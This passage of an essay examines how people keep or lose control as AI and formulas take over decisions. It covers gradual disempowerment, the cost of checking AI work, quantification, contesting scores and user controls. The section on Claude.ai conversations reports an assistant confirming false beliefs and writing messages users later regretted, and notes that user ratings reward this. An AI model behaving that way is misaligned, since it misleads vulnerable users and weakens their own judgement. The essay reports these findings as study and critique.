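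### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose control even where the measures are accurate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people act on them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. A government that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights, whether or not it cares about its citizens.

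AI could remove the second reason and weaken the deliberate actions too. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software. Consumers can buy coffee because they earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US output had stayed at around 60% for over a century, but if wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Problems in one system would also spread to others, since companies that gained from replacing workers could spend the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion.

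Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the absolute version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food. In the relative version, they may be richer than ever while a growing share of economic decisions has nothing to do with them. Standard statistics would show a boom, and a person might not notice her loss of control because her income goes up every year.

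Critics dispute several of the scenario's assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines this account and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. But a gradual process leaves time to interrupt it, and people would still have the power to do so for much of that time. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that pressures in one area undermine resistance in another, which is plausible but hard to test.

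In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace present debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s and argue against expecting artificial general intelligence to create a truly post-human bureaucracy. If organisations will always need people, then people will keep some leverage. But only a few people might have it. A state that relied on 5,000 engineers would have to listen to them, but not necessarily to anyone else.

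Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the idea that influence depends on labour. Most no longer work, yet governments in many democracies are very careful not to offend them, because they vote. This suggests that deliberate control can survive without economic usefulness. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because pensioners won their entitlements in societies that needed workers, and today's workers support those entitlements partly because they expect to retire.

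### Whether anyone can still check

Steering also requires people to notice that something is wrong. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this as a gap between two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. When automation is cheap but verification is expensive, a company can profit by using AI whose work nobody has checked. The output satisfies the company's measures but may go against what people intended, and economic statistics still count it as growth.

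The number of checks doesn't always have to grow with the number of decisions. A random sample of 1,000 decisions shows the error rate to within about three percentage points, whether there were 10,000 decisions or ten million. Sampling is much worse at finding rare disasters. If one decision in 100,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 will miss them all 99% of the time. Sampling also only works if the people who check the sample can recognise errors.

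Catalini and colleagues think this ability will shrink. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work stops producing people who can check it. They also warn against having AI check AI, because the two may share blind spots. In a column for the magazine *Prospect*, the philosopher Sasha Mudd argues more generally that a society devoted to ever more efficient shortcuts to knowledge will "fundamentally enfeeble our capacity to learn". She considers this a more serious danger than rogue AI or lost jobs.

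People can lose a skill without losing control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but still gets where she wants to go using satellite navigation. On their view, a lost skill matters only if she needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her, or act on that judgement. Mudd's worry is therefore best read as a worry about particular skills. A doctor who has forgotten how to calculate a dose by hand has lost little as long as she can still tell when a dose looks wrong.

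### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people are already losing control to AI assistants. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer website of the AI company Anthropic, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

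- Reality distortion, as when the assistant confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against him.
- Value judgement distortion, as when a user asks the assistant to decide whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion, as when a user sends word for word the romantic messages that the assistant wrote.

One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Of the three kinds of distortion, severe potential was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, and was above 0.01% for each of the other two. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, which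 made up about 40% of use.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message the assistant had drafted. They regretted it afterwards, and a typical comment was "It wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgement, but this would be hard to detect because the user would have to realise what had happened and return to the same conversation to say so.

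Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. Users can therefore express regret through their ratings, but they can't flag an error they still believe. If developers train on such ratings, feedback from the users who most need a correction will push the model away from giving one.

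Researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used a standard preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each prompt. This did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers.

These figures are rough. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe". Rare events are also easy to overcount. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,100 conversations, and a grader that wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe would produce 750 of them by mistake. Undercounting is just as possible, because the researchers saw single conversations and not what people did afterwards. The ratings are also limited, because nobody knows how the same users would have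 rated a less accommodating answer.

The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have come to trust the assistant with more personal matters, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

The study is mostly relevant to autonomy. Two of its four authors also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they say that people could lose influence over the economy and culture whether or not there is much situational disempowerment. Low rates of it in chatbot conversations are therefore weak evidence against that scenario. High ratings also don't show that users had lost anything they wanted to keep. Most of them asked for the verdicts and scripts they got, and some people like to defer. The smoker defers too, but she set terms and an end date, and few of these users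 seem to have done either.

### Numbers as a check on power

The case against the argument starts with the officials whose judgement measures replaced. For most of history, someone who wanted a loan, a job or early release from prison depended on an official who didn't have to explain the decision. Porter, the historian on whom Nguyen relies, argues that officials usually turned to strict calculation because outsiders distrusted them. His main American example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law required the benefits of flood control projects to exceed their costs, and railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged the Corps' figures. Under this pressure, the engineers gave up much of their discretion and adopted uniform rules that their opponents could check.

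Numbers can also help people who have no expertise or connections. American banks have had to publish figures on their mortgage lending since the 1970s. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used these figures to show that local lenders made about five times as many home loans in white areas as in black areas with similar incomes. A family refused a loan could not have proved this pattern alone. The city's largest banks soon promised tens of millions of dollars in new loans.

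Formulas are also often more accurate than experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts had no advantage, and experts did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

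This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to protect people by putting a human in charge of each decision. If a parole board makes more mistakes than a formula, some prisoners stay in prison because a person made the decision instead of the formula. Letting people override a formula also leads to mistakes. Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts that a professor will go to the cinema every week, until the week he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl and others later found that experts who are allowed to make exceptions make too many, and end up less accurate than if they had followed the formula.

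All these studies took the outcome as given. A formula may predict rearrest better than a parole board does, but that doesn't show that the board should care about rearrest. An arrest is itself a proxy for crime, and it depends partly on where the police patrol. The evidence supports using formulas to predict an outcome that people have chosen for good reasons.

Porter's defence also depends on people being able to check the numbers, which many newer measures don't allow. The Corps' opponents could recalculate its figures, and a prisoner can add up a published list of points. Nobody can do this with a reward model that has billions of parameters, or with a credit score whose formula is a trade secret. Such a number limits the discretion of the clerk who has to follow it but increases that of whoever designed it, which fits Porter's own description of quantification as "a way of making decisions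 without seeming to decide".

A public formula tends to reduce domination because officials can't decide on a whim, but it can also reduce steering for people with unusual cases. The widower might have persuaded a shop manager to give the driver five more minutes. Whether the formula leaves him better off overall depends on how many managers would have listened, and on how they would have answered customers they disliked.

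### Who chooses the measure

If the choice of target matters more than the choice between formula and expert, people keep the most control by helping to choose the target. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to organisations that serve people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they thought the charity should share out the food, for instance how to weigh poverty against driving distance. Each model's choice counted as a vote on where a donation should go. When the researchers applied the method to past donations, it allocated more food to poorer areas without longer drives.

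The models in this system still stood in for people, but each person had built her own model and could see whether it represented her. The charity's small size and broad agreement on its purpose also helped. A test on past data doesn't show whether people would keep their models up to date for years. For a measure that affects millions, most people can at best vote for someone who appoints the person who chooses it, so they depend more on being able to object afterwards.

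### Contesting a measure

England's school-leaving grades in 2020 show that people can overturn a measure quickly. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grades they expected and adjusted them with a formula based partly on each school's past results. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades. A gifted pupil at a school where nobody had ever earned a top grade had almost no chance of getting one, while small classes, which are more common in private schools, largely kept their teachers' grades. Students received their results on 13 August and protested. The government abandoned the formula on 17 August.

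The reversal also supports the case for formulas. With teachers' grades restored, well over a third of entries received an A or A*, compared with about a quarter the year before. Ofqual had wanted to prevent this increase. Students regained some control, but the grades became less comparable with those of earlier years.

Their protest worked because hundreds of thousands of people got their results on the same day, could compare them, and had a minister to blame. People affected by a measure rarely have these advantages. The Canadian driver whose insurer checked his credit score had no one to protest with, because other customers didn't know that theirs had been checked too.

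The right to contest a score can help such people. In a study published by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2012, researchers helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About 26% disputed something that might have affected their score, 21% got at least one change, and 13% saw their score change. Many reports therefore contained errors, and complaints could remove them. However, the participants had expert help, which most people who suspect a mistake lack. Disputes also correct only the facts in the file, and give people no say in how much a late payment should count or whether an insurer should see the score.

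### Controls that users set themselves

For matters that concern mainly one person, she could set the objective herself. There is trial evidence that this can work. When Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave people a tool for limiting their own screen time, they cut their use of the most tempting apps by about 16%, although nobody paid them to use it. As in the smoker's arrangement, but in a milder form, they chose the goal and the tool made it harder to give in later.

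Other controls do much less than they seem to. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for a more open internet, published *Does This Button Work?*, a study of more than 20,000 YouTube users. Volunteers installed a browser extension that let them reject a video with one click. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups in which the click sent YouTube a different signal, or none at all, and then counted how many similar videos YouTube went on to recommend:

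| What the click told YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend this channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube objected that it doesn't intend buttons like "Not interested" to block whole topics, because that could trap viewers in an echo chamber. That may be a good reason, but a viewer who presses the button probably thinks she is making a decision, while YouTube treats her choice as a hint.

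People may not notice the difference between having a lot of control and having very little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to rely on a statistical model. They chose the model considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and how much they could adjust them made little difference. This is good for accuracy, because small adjustments do little damage to a good forecast. But it also suggests that a company could satisfy many users' wish for control with a slider that hardly does anything.

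Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to find out whether users have control. The Mozilla experiment used a better method, comparing outcomes for people who used a control with outcomes for people whose button did nothing. Outsiders had to build a browser extension to run this test, but companies could run it on their own controls at little cost and publish the results.

Even a control that works perfectly only helps with outcomes that can differ between people. Two neighbours can have different feeds, but they have to share the grading system for an exam they both take and the flood defences on their river. The widower could tell the supermarket that he prefers a slower delivery, but the driver's schedule also affects the next ten customers, and the driver may have his own preference about how long to stay and talk.
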